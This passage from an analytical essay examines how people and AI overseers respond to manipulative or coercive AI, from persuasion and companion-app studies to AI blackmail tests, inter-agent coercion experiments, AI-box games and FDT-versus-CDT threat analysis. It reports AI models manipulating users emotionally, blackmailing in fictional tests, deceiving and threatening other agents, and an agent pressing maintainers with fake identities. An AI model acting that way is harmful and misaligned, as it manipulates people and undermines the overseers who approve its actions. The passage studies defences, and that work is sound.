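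These participants are the closest here to people who believe an AI is manipulative. They knew its goal and knew it had been instructed to hide it, yet it still moved their opinions by 6.3 points. This was not necessarily irrational, because an accurate fact is still some evidence even if the speaker chose it to support one side. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, and the average could be the same whether listeners discounted only the weak claims or discounted every claim by half.

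The figure also comes from favorable conditions, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. They also note that people may grow used to such notices.

A warning can also make people think less of an AI without much reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real interpersonal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters people and takes their side. Some saw a banner disclosing the sycophancy, and others saw one that also described its impact. The banners lowered people's opinion of the AI, including how objective they thought it was, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research: disclosure changed how people judged AI-generated content more readily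 than it changed what they selected or shared.

The results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice stated the exact conclusion the chatbot would push, so people could think of objections in advance. People who are warned that an AI tends to flatter still don't know which of its judgements to discount. The book buyers knew which titles the chatbot was promoting, but they had no position to defend and little to lose. None of the experiments compared these explanations directly.

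Someone can distrust an AI without giving its advice less weight. For example, a software maintainer might call an agent manipulative and still merge its code because the explanation sounded good.

### Pressure to stay in a conversation

The chatbots in those experiments mostly relied on argument. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, sometimes respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the user's side of the conversation. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to an average of 37.4 percent of the goodbyes. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

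The researchers then tested whether such messages keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye. They were free to leave as soon as it replied. After a neutral reply, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After an appeal to their curiosity, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After four other kinds of appeal, including appeals to guilt, they sent an average of between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

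Not all of these extra messages show that the pressure worked. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43 percent replied politely and 15 percent objected. Someone who writes back to say that the chatbot is being creepy has not complied with it. When the chatbot appealed to curiosity, however, everyone in that part of the sample showed interest in what it had to say.

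The researchers also showed the messages to 1,137 other people, who rated all five appeals as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The appeals that sounded needy or controlling made these raters more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, but the appeal to curiosity, which was the most effective form of pressure, did not. The researchers did not ask the original participants whether they felt manipulated.

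Older research also found people deferring to robots they had reason to distrust. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In the newer chatbot studies, participants received an explicit warning instead of seeing a mistake. These studies suggest that people can still defer after a warning, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result shows that their deference can weaken considerably.

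### Threats against people

The best-known tests of AI blackmail measured what the AI would do. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests in which models acted as agents in fictional companies. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested were willing in at least some cases to take harmful actions, including blackmail, when something stood in the way of their goals, according to a version of the text in the study materials of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

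The people being blackmailed were fictional, so the tests don't measure how often real people would give in to an AI's threat. They do provide some evidence about whether an AI might make one, which matters to anyone judging how dangerous it is.

Two real incidents provide a little evidence of how people respond to pressure from an AI. In the AI Security Institute's case, an agent used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Because fake identities hide the AI, a target may believe that several human users are asking for the same thing. The matplotlib maintainer, by contrast, knew that an AI agent had written the attack on him. He had already rejected the agent's code, and he responded with a public account of what had happened.

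Two refusals are too few to show how often people refuse. They are also a selected sample, because maintainers who resist are more likely to report it than those who give in, who may be ashamed or never learn that an AI was involved. An investor has said that an AI agent blackmailed an employee, but the account is second-hand and unverified, so it can't supply the missing evidence.

### Threats against other AI systems

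Researchers can test threats on AI systems thousands of times without frightening people. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, did so in three simulated workplaces, where one AI agent asked another to approve a rule-breaking request about a privacy policy, computer code or a research report. They instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could impose real penalties within the simulation.

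They then compared approval rates with those in runs where the agent had no such instruction. The table shows the average increase in percentage points. The first column covers only runs in which the agent tried the method and followed its other instructions, and the second covers every run in which it was told to try the method.

| Method | When the agent tried it | In all runs with the instruction |
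|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.53 | 31.20 |
| Persuasion | 17.68 | 18.94 |
| Coercion | 14.96 | 5.72 |

The two figures for coercion differ widely, largely because some agents refused to attempt it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 percent of its runs. Attempted coercion raised approvals by around 30 points for the code and the research report, but had no detectable effect on the privacy requests.

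Even 14.96 points probably overstates the effect of the threats. The agent making the threats could keep asking after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so some approvals may have come from the extra chances. When Smith and colleagues corrected for the way they selected runs, they estimated the effect of attempted coercion at between about 6 and 10 points. The agents that threatened most did no better than the others. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 percent of its runs and won approval in 18 percent, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats.

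On Nozick's analysis, a threat coerces someone only if they comply partly to avoid the consequence. The 943 approvals that followed a threat show no sign of this. Nearly all came either in the overseeing agent's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case, and no approval message gave the threat as a reason. The overseer may have found the arguments convincing. Smith and colleagues also consider whether the arguments let it yield without appearing to, as happens among people and states. The messages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, since an AI's stated reason may differ from what produced its decision.

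When the overseer rejected a request after a threat, it pointed out the coercion 80 percent of the time and stated that the threat did not affect its assessment 77 percent of the time. It judged requests on their merits even when this put a named person in the scenario at risk. It was much worse at resisting falsehoods, which it often could not check, so an overseer that reliably dismisses threats may still approve a dangerous request because of a lie.

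Threats also had a downside for the agent making them. In a fourth simulation, two agents negotiated the time of a meeting. An agent using coercion got its preferred time in 53.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent for an agent that negotiated fairly, but 44.7 percent of the coercive agent's runs ended with no meeting. An agent using deception got its preferred time more often, in 69.7 percent of runs, and only 13.4 percent of its runs ended with no meeting.

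We can't infer human behavior from these results, because a language model has no job, reputation or family to protect, and the consequences it faced were only simulated. A frightened person might give in far more often.

### What remains untested

None of these studies tested how people behave toward an AI they believe is hostile and able to hurt them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew the chatbot was trying to influence them, but it could do nothing to those who disagreed. The AI-box games are closer in theme, but a human plays the AI, trying to talk a guard into releasing it, and the danger is pretend.

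The gap is partly due to research ethics. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot justify causing participants real harm, and a convincing threat of serious harm would raise the same problem. The human experiments therefore used small stakes, such as an opinion, a book, a small bonus or a minute of someone's time. A person with much more to lose might check an AI's claims more carefully, or might give in more readily.

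The experiments also don't show whether the remedies from economic theory work for people in practice. None tested whether people who adopt a strict rule in advance keep to it when an AI argues for an exception, or whether people who learn to resist a manipulative AI also start to reject its good advice.

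## When is it rational to refuse to listen?

Someone who doubts that she can correctly discount a manipulative AI's words could decline to read them. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who reasons perfectly never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she decides, which seems to rule out refusing. But his proof relies on assumptions that can fail when the evidence comes from an adviser that wants to mislead her.

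### Good's theorem

Suppose a person has to choose among several acts and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which compares the value of looking first with the value of choosing now:

Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) × EU(a | eₖ)

Here P(eₖ) is the probability that the observation has result eₖ, and EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of act a given that result. The left side is her expected utility if she looks first and picks the best act for each result, and the right side is her expected utility if she picks one act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she could still pick the same act for every result. It is larger if some result would change her choice.

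The software maintainer from the earlier example gains 10 points from merging clean code, loses 200 from merging a back door, and thinks one submission in ten has one. Without more evidence, she rejects everything and gets 0. Suppose she can run a free scan that flags 90 percent of the code with back doors and 10 percent of the clean code. If she merges whatever passes, she gains an average of 6.1 points per submission, which is 0.81 × 10 from clean code minus 0.01 × 200 from back doors.

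The theorem applies even when the evidence is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a bettor who can hear a free racing tip from someone she may not trust. She only needs an opinion about how likely the horse is to win given each possible tip. If neither tip would change her bet, she ignores what she hears and loses nothing. A particular tip may still mislead her, since the theorem concerns only what she can expect on average.

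On Good's assumptions, the maintainer should read the agent's message no matter how manipulative she thinks it is. The judge facing the self-interested prosecutor was in this position, since his evidence on average neither helped nor harmed her.

### Where the proof fails

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes explicit two relevant assumptions. One is that the person is certain she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who lacks this certainty because he believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better not to look at the result.

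Doubts about one's own reasoning can matter even when they are much milder than this. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will update their beliefs correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. The experiments on AI persuasion give ordinary people some reason to be unsure. A manipulative adviser makes the problem worse because it can look for the mistakes a particular listener tends to make.

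Ahmed and Salow argue that even a person who updates correctly can end up worse off by looking at evidence. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbors. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, so the observer thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. She then buys a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even, and she loses. She makes the opposite mistake whenever the number is even. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know exactly which three positions her glance has left open. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work this way, but if it can, a person may also be misled by an argument without being able to tell exactly what she has learned from it.

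The other assumption is that looking changes only her beliefs. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

Looking can also change how other people behave. Suppose two firms each decide how many units to make, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If neither sees the other's decision, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its decision before choosing, the first makes 6. The second firm's best response is then to make 3, which earns it 9. It would be better off if it could show the first firm that it wasn't watching. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) cites games like this, where moving first is an advantage, as cases where extra information hurts a player.

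Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show through a series of examples in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that almost any combination of winners and losers is possible when one player learns more. The information may even help only the player who doesn't receive it. An informed outsider can exploit this. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir measure such an outsider's power to manipulate a game in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, using the outcomes he can bring about through what he tells the players.

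A prediction that someone will look at evidence can make looking a bad choice, just as a reaction to looking can. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which a person can check the weather before choosing between two boxes. A reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects him to check, and $2 in a white box if she doesn't. He thinks each prediction equally likely. If he doesn't check, he takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If he checks, he becomes confident that she predicted it and takes the black box. Under causal decision theory, which treats the boxes' contents as already fixed, checking is worth only 50 cents, because he
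initially gives the black box a one-half chance of containing $1.

If a project is known to read and answer long messages, AI agents have a reason to send more of them and to tailor them to the people who reply. A project can avoid giving agents that reason by being known to delete such messages unread.

### A rule for deciding whether to listen

For a person who can be misled, a rough rule is to listen only if

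chance of honest advice × its benefit > chance of manipulation × its success rate × the loss

Suppose the maintainer thinks a message has a 0.9 chance of being honest advice worth 1 point and a 0.1 chance of being manipulation. Manipulation would succeed 5 percent of the time, and she would then lose 1,000 points. The expected benefit of reading it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 points. She should leave the message unread, even though it is probably honest and she would see through 95 percent of manipulative ones.

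She should listen when less is at stake. If she would lose only 10 points by being manipulated, the expected loss is 0.05. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even loss is 180 points. The possible loss from most everyday chatbot advice is well below any comparable level, so a general refusal to listen to AI would be a poor policy even for someone who is fairly easy to fool.

She can also reduce the loss herself. If she tests the code on an isolated machine, or if the project requires a second person to approve every merge, a successful manipulation might lose her 100 points instead of 1,000. The expected loss is then 0.5 points, so reading the message is worth the risk.

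The rule doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the rule is for people who act once they are convinced. An ideal reasoner with the original figures would read the message, notice that it had convinced her, and still not act on it, because acting on convincing messages would lose her an average of 4.1 points per message. She would end up with 0, the same as if she had never read it.

The success rate of manipulation is the hardest figure to estimate. With a loss of 1,000 points, reading is worthwhile only if manipulation works less than 0.9 percent of the time, or about once in 111 attempts. Hardly anyone could know whether her own rate is that low. People tend not to notice the manipulations that succeed, so having no memory of being fooled is weak evidence of how often it happens.

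### When a good argument is weak evidence

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a broader policy of this kind. "Epistemic" means having to do with belief, and "learned helplessness" is a psychologist's term for giving up after repeated failures. A person who has learned that she judges certain arguments badly stops trying to judge them and keeps the opinion she had before.

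Alexander came to this view by reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Velikovsky's argument seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind after reading other unorthodox historians. Their theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's, but they contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what the professors believed.

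His reasoning follows from Bayes's rule. A persuasive argument is evidence for its conclusion only to the extent that the arguer would be less likely to produce one if the conclusion were false. Suppose human contributors can argue convincingly for 90 percent of clean submissions and 10 percent of those with back doors. A convincing argument then multiplies the odds that the code is clean by 9, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The maintainer can be 98.8 percent sure, above the 95.2 percent she needs. If an AI agent can argue convincingly for 99 percent of clean code and 90 percent of code with back doors, its argument multiplies the odds by only 1.1. She can be 90.8 percent sure and should reject the code. She should therefore give less weight to an agent's arguments the better it is at arguing for any conclusion.

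This applies to arguments she can judge only by how convincing they seem. If the agent points to a line of code and she can run a test that would fail if the agent were wrong, the result is good evidence however eloquent the agent is. Alexander likewise limits the policy to infamously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks people with less education should apply it more widely, because almost anyone could out-argue them.

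One objection is that the policy also shuts out true warnings, and Alexander largely concedes this. He writes that people who never develop the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. He adds that what sounds too strange to consider depends on one's upbringing, and that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange.

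Suppose one honest message in a hundred is a warning that would save the maintainer 1,000 points, while the others are worth 1. Honest advice is then worth about 11 points on average, so under the listening rule the expected benefit of reading is 9.9, which exceeds the expected loss of 5. But a manipulator can also write false warnings. If these raise its success rate from 5 to 10 percent, the expected loss rises to 10 and refusing is very slightly better. When both true warnings and successful manipulation have large effects, the decision depends on estimates nobody can make precisely.

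Alexander's example of medicine suggests a way around the problem. Doctors often ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for institutions to review the evidence as a whole. True findings still reach them, but later. Similarly, a maintainer can pass an agent's warning to a security team without deciding whether she believes it. The objection is therefore strongest when a warning is urgent and nobody else can check it. A manipulator would also want her to think she is in that situation.

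### The AI-box games

A person might instead decide beforehand not to give in, and then listen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devised a role-playing game in 2002 to challenge people who were sure they could do this. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer and the other as a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours.

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words by accident doesn't count. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may step out of character. In the first two games, gatekeepers would receive $10 and $20 if they didn't release the AI player.

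By his own account, Yudkowsky played the AI in five games, and the gatekeeper released him in three. He won the first two, in March and July 2002. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three later games against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first of these and lost the other two.

The players agreed to reveal nothing except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted this because he thought critics who read the conversation would say they would have resisted that particular argument. But the secrecy means nobody else can find out why the gatekeepers gave in. A commenter on a later game pointed out that the gatekeepers may have wanted to publicize the danger of AI, or that the AI player may have bribed them. There is no sign that either happened, but a transcript would have helped rule out both.

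*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes that later game. The gatekeeper had been certain of winning but gave in after about four hours. The two players lived together and had staked no money. In the discussion, another person said they had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many such wins go unreported. Two others offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no one could get them to release the AI.

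Even a complete record would prove little about real guards. The gatekeepers knew that releasing the AI would harm nobody, which made it easier to give in. But they faced only a human opponent for a few hours, while a real guard might face a far more capable AI every working day. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules also remove most of the protections a real guard could have. A gatekeeper must keep talking, may not consult friends, and has to accept the AI player's account of any test result. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game continues as if the week had passed. At most, the games suggest that a firm intention can fail when a person has nothing else to rely on. They provide no evidence that a guard would fail if he could leave the conversation or needed a colleague's approval to open the box.

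### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The wax keeps the crew safe by blocking out the song, and the ropes hold Ulysses back when he hears it and wants to follow.

His method can make listening worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Under the original figures for the listening rule, the maintainer might bind herself to a strict procedure that cuts the manipulator's success rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent but also makes her miss half the benefit of honest advice. Reading the message would then gain her 0.45 points from honest advice and lose her 0.1 to manipulation, a net gain of 0.35. Not reading it would give her 0, and reading it without the procedure would lose her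 4.1.

Binding oneself has drawbacks beyond missing good advice. Ulysses, tied to the mast, could not have helped if the ship had caught fire. He also depended on his crew, and an AI that can't persuade the person who is bound may try to persuade the people who enforce the restriction. Ulysses knew exactly which temptation was coming, but a project's rule has to cover submissions that nobody has yet imagined, so it will sometimes delay an urgent repair.

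The ropes held Ulysses no matter what he came to believe. Most commitments are weaker, and the maintainer can break a project rule with one click. Suppose she has resolved never to let an agent's argument persuade her to merge code, and then reads an argument that seems decisive. Is it still rational for her to keep her resolution?

Often the ordinary calculation already favors keeping it. With the original figures, 1,000 messages would include 900 honest ones and 5 manipulative ones that convince her. At best, all the honest messages convince her too, and a convincing message is then 99.4 percent likely to be honest. But the possible loss is so large that she still loses about 4.5 points on average by acting on one, so she can have good reason to refuse even when she thinks the agent is almost certainly right.

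The harder case is an argument that changes the figures themselves, such as an apparent proof that this agent is honest. If she accepts it, merging now looks best, so causal decision theory recommends merging. Functional decision theory often favors keeping the resolution, because a policy of giving way to such proofs would also lead her to merge with manipulators who can fake them.

A related dispute is about plans in general. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which a person carries out a plan because it was the best one when she made it. Ahmed and Salow instead assume "sophisticated choice", in which she predicts what she will want later and plans around it. On that view, a resolution she expects to break won't protect her, so she needs a constraint she can't break, such as ropes.

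She has little reason to abandon her resolution just because she can't answer this argument. She expected a skilled manipulator to produce arguments whose flaws she couldn't find, and she made the resolution for exactly this situation. Keeping it means acting against her present judgement, which would be a serious objection if she knew that the argument was sound, but she knows only that she can't find a flaw in it.

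A better reason would be evidence that the agent could not easily have produced if its claim were false. The maintainer can specify such evidence when she makes the rule. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, which one can do without learning the answer. For example, the project could choose two reviewers who haven't read the agent's message and merge code only if both find it safe. A sound submission could still get through, and the maintainer would not have to decide whether the argument that persuaded her was honest.

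Sometimes no such check is available and the agent demands an immediate, irreversible decision. If the possible loss is far larger than the gain, she should keep her resolution, even though this means she will occasionally reject a sound argument. If the loss is small, she probably did not need to bind herself.

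## Should one give in to a threat the AI can carry out?

Refusing to read an AI's messages does not protect anyone from a threat the AI can carry out. If refusing to give in would bring about a harm much worse than giving in, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends giving in. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing if the AI threatens only people it expects to give in and can predict this accurately enough. If the AI demands little and threatens great harm, its predictions would have to be almost perfect for FDT to recommend refusing, so FDT will often recommend giving in too.

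### The blackmail case

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyzes a blackmail problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that he will pay. Her predictions are always right. The victim learns by letter that the program is running.

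Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories as rules for choosing an act *a* after observing *x*, which here is the letter:

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, P stands for the victim's beliefs, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. The "do" operation sets one thing to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. The victim sets his physical act in the CDT rule and the output of his decision procedure in the FDT rule.

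If he follows CDT, he reasons that nothing he does now can change the fact that the program is running. He would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so he pays. If he follows FDT, he treats the blackmailer's prediction as also depending on his decision procedure. If that procedure outputs "pay", she foresees this and runs the program, and he loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she foresees that too and never runs the program, and he loses nothing. So he refuses, even after receiving the letter.

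This blackmailer's predictions are never wrong, so she never sends the letter to anyone who would refuse. Followers of CDT would gladly have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse before she made her prediction, but doing so no longer helps once the letter arrives.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

A blackmailer who makes mistakes will threaten some people who refuse, and they will suffer the full harm. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a 0.09 percent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. This is less than the $1,000 that a payer loses, so FDT still recommends refusing. If the chance of error were 0.11 percent, a refuser would lose $1,100 on average and FDT would recommend paying. (The paper has 0.011 percent here, apparently a misprint, since a refuser would then lose only $110.)

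Their calculation assumes that she always recognizes people who would pay. Suppose instead that she is right about payers and refusers alike with probability *q*, and call the harm *H* and the demand *d*. A payer receives a threat with probability *q* and loses *q* × *d* on average. A refuser receives one with probability 1 − *q* and loses (1 − *q*) × *H* on average. Refusing is the better policy if

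(1 − *q*) × *H* < *q* × *d*, or equivalently *q* > *H* / (*H* + *d*)

The table shows the accuracy this requires when the harm is $1,000,000.

| Demand | Refusing is the better policy if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 | 99.9999% |
| $1,000 | 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 90.9% |
| $500,000 | 66.7% |

A larger demand makes refusing more attractive because those who give in lose more. If the demand is nearly as large as the threatened harm, refusing is better even if the blackmailer's predictions of who will give in are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

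The software maintainer's case is closer to the bottom of the table. Suppose the agent threatens her with a hostile post that would lose her 50 points. By the earlier figures, merging its code would lose her 11 points on average. Refusing is the better policy if the agent can predict her response with more than 50/61, or about 82 percent, accuracy. An agent that has read years of her public messages might be that accurate.

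Whether FDT recommends refusing also depends on how the agent predicts the maintainer's response. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a predictor with an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. People who smoke there are more likely to have cancer, but the lesion does not respond to anyone's reasoning, so FDT recommends smoking if one likes it. If the agent predicts that the maintainer will yield because most volunteers of her age do, her reasoning likewise has no effect on the prediction, and FDT agrees with CDT. If it uses a detailed model of how she thinks, FDT can recommend refusing. Many real predictions would fall between the two, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

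### Threats sent to everyone

Some threateners threaten everyone they can reach, without predicting who will give in. A reputation for refusing does not deter them, so someone who refuses suffers the harm every time.

Even a few threateners who ignore predictions can make refusing worse than paying. Let *u* be their share of all threateners, and suppose the rest predict perfectly. Someone who would pay always receives a threat and loses the demand, *d*, while someone who would refuse is threatened only by those who ignore predictions and loses *u* × *H* on average, where *H* is the threatened harm. Refusing is better only if *u* is below *d*/*H*, which is one in 1,000 for the $1,000 demand. If the other threateners predict correctly 99.95 percent of the time, the limit falls to about one in 2,000.

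AI agents can be indiscriminate in this way. In the simulated workplaces described earlier, Kimi K2.6, under instructions to use coercion, made threats in nearly every run but seldom won approval, so it was evidently not deciding when to threaten by predicting who would yield. Software also makes it easy to send threats to everyone, as the history of spam suggests.

The maintainer might try to yield to indiscriminate threats and refuse those that depend on a prediction of her response. But a threatener who predicts this would have a reason to look indiscriminate, for example by sending the same message to a hundred projects.

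In 2026, people interested in FDT argued online about whether it requires refusing every threat. It doesn't, since Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which it recommends paying. Those who pointed this out added that FDT recommends refusal only against someone who simulates the target well and acts on the result, which they thought almost never happens. The rule of never giving in comes from a society in Yudkowsky's online fiction. Another participant argued that constant refusal deters only an opponent that acts as a single rational decision-maker. A country that never gives in may still face new threats, because the government threatening it changes every few years, and a new government that knows little about the country may wrongly expect it to yield. The same may be true of AI agents, since a newly released model may have no information about how a project responded to earlier models.

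### Reasons to refuse under either theory

When the AI's predictions are too poor for FDT to recommend refusal, there may still be ordinary reasons to refuse, which CDT also recognizes.

The AI may not carry out the threat. The blackmailer's program runs by itself, but most threateners have to decide after a refusal whether to follow through, when doing so may gain them nothing. The maintainer would lose 11 points by merging and 50 if the agent published its post. If she thinks the chance that it will publish is below 22 percent, she does better to reject the code. But publishing a post takes an AI agent almost no effort, and the agent may have been set up to follow through automatically.

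Giving in may also invite further demands. Suppose the maintainer loses 11 points each time she yields, and each time there is a 90 percent chance of another demand. If she always yields, she loses 110 points on average. If she refuses the first demand, she loses only 50, provided the agent then leaves her alone. Paying $1,000 to stop a program is a better choice when no further demands will follow.

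Finally, a threat can be evidence that what the AI is asking for is harmful. An agent with sound code has less need to threaten anyone, so the maintainer may now think a back door more likely. At a probability of 30 percent, merging would lose her 53 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 200), which is worse than the post. Someone who pays a demand for money knows what he will lose, but when a dangerous AI demands access or approval, the main harm from yielding may come from what it does next.

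None of this helps when the demand is small and final, the harm is enormous, and the AI will certainly inflict it if refused. The two theories disagree most sharply in that case if the AI is also a very good predictor.

### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice about such cases "insane". He imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if exposed, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, but not infallible. The victim is certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT tells him to refuse because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of his options.

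In the comments on Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT objected that the theory would recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. Schwarz agreed but replied that his objection needs only one case in which the blackmailer is fallible and FDT still says to refuse. One such case is a demand for $1 where ruin amounts to a loss of $1,000,000 and the blackmailer is right 99.99995 percent of the time. A refuser then loses 50 cents on average, while a payer loses almost exactly $1. FDT therefore recommends refusing, although about one refuser in two million is ruined to avoid paying $1.

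Another defender argued that this unlucky refuser is rare, and that situations in which FDT does better are more likely than those in which CDT does. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish people would often do better on average by following FDT, but he doesn't think this settles what a person should do. He prefers to ask which theory gives the better result in each decision, regardless of how the decision arose. By that test, the follower of CDT loses $1 and the follower of FDT loses everything. He admits that he can't prove his test is right, and that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

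A further reply is that the person reading the letter may exist only inside the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would stop the real threat from ever being made. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. (Threats against simulated copies raise problems of their own.)

His more technical complaint is that a person applying FDT must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate what would follow. In the blackmail case, the answer follows from the stated way the prediction works. But an actual AI might have an outdated and partial picture of the person it threatens, and there is no agreed method for working out how far its prediction would then depend on her decision.

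Schwarz's own solution is to change what a person cares about. If the victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, refusing is rational even under CDT. A blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. The victim gets the protection FDT is meant to provide, and his refusal makes sense in the moment because it is what he most wants.

The pride has to be strong enough that someone facing the original demand would value defiance at more than $999,000, the difference between the harm and the payment. One commenter complained that this approach mixes up goals with strategies and leaves no independent way to compare decision theories. A practical disadvantage is that pride doesn't depend on whether refusing deters anyone. A follower of FDT who learned that a threat had gone to everybody would usually pay a small demand, while the proud person would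 refuse and suffer the harm. But many people already have some pride, and few people under pressure could calculate what FDT requires.

### A rational disposition and a rational act

Even if it is rational to become someone who refuses, refusing might still be irrational once the threat is made. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives an example that he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot his children one by one. The police are 15 minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so they can't identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show he is serious.

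The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so wants the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

Taking the drug is clearly rational, but Parfit holds that what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though it is part of the plan that saves his family. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) continues his long argument on this subject with the philosopher David Gauthier, who connected the rationality of an act with the rationality of the disposition behind it. Parfit holds that a good reason to acquire a disposition need not be a good reason to act on it later.

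Schwarz takes much the same view of blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if refusing is the best policy, refusing is the rational act. Some defenders of FDT avoid this dispute by treating the theory as a general resolution to act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to acting. On that reading, a person can carry out the resolution without claiming that each refusal is rational in isolation. It is a psychological question whether people can keep such a resolution when they are about to be ruined.

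The drug also depends on the robber being able to see that the man has changed and still being able to call off the threat. These conditions may not hold when an AI makes the threat. In the blackmail case, the program is already running and its author can't stop it, so taking the drug after the letter arrived would only ruin the victim. A disposition deters threateners who learn of it in time and respond to it.

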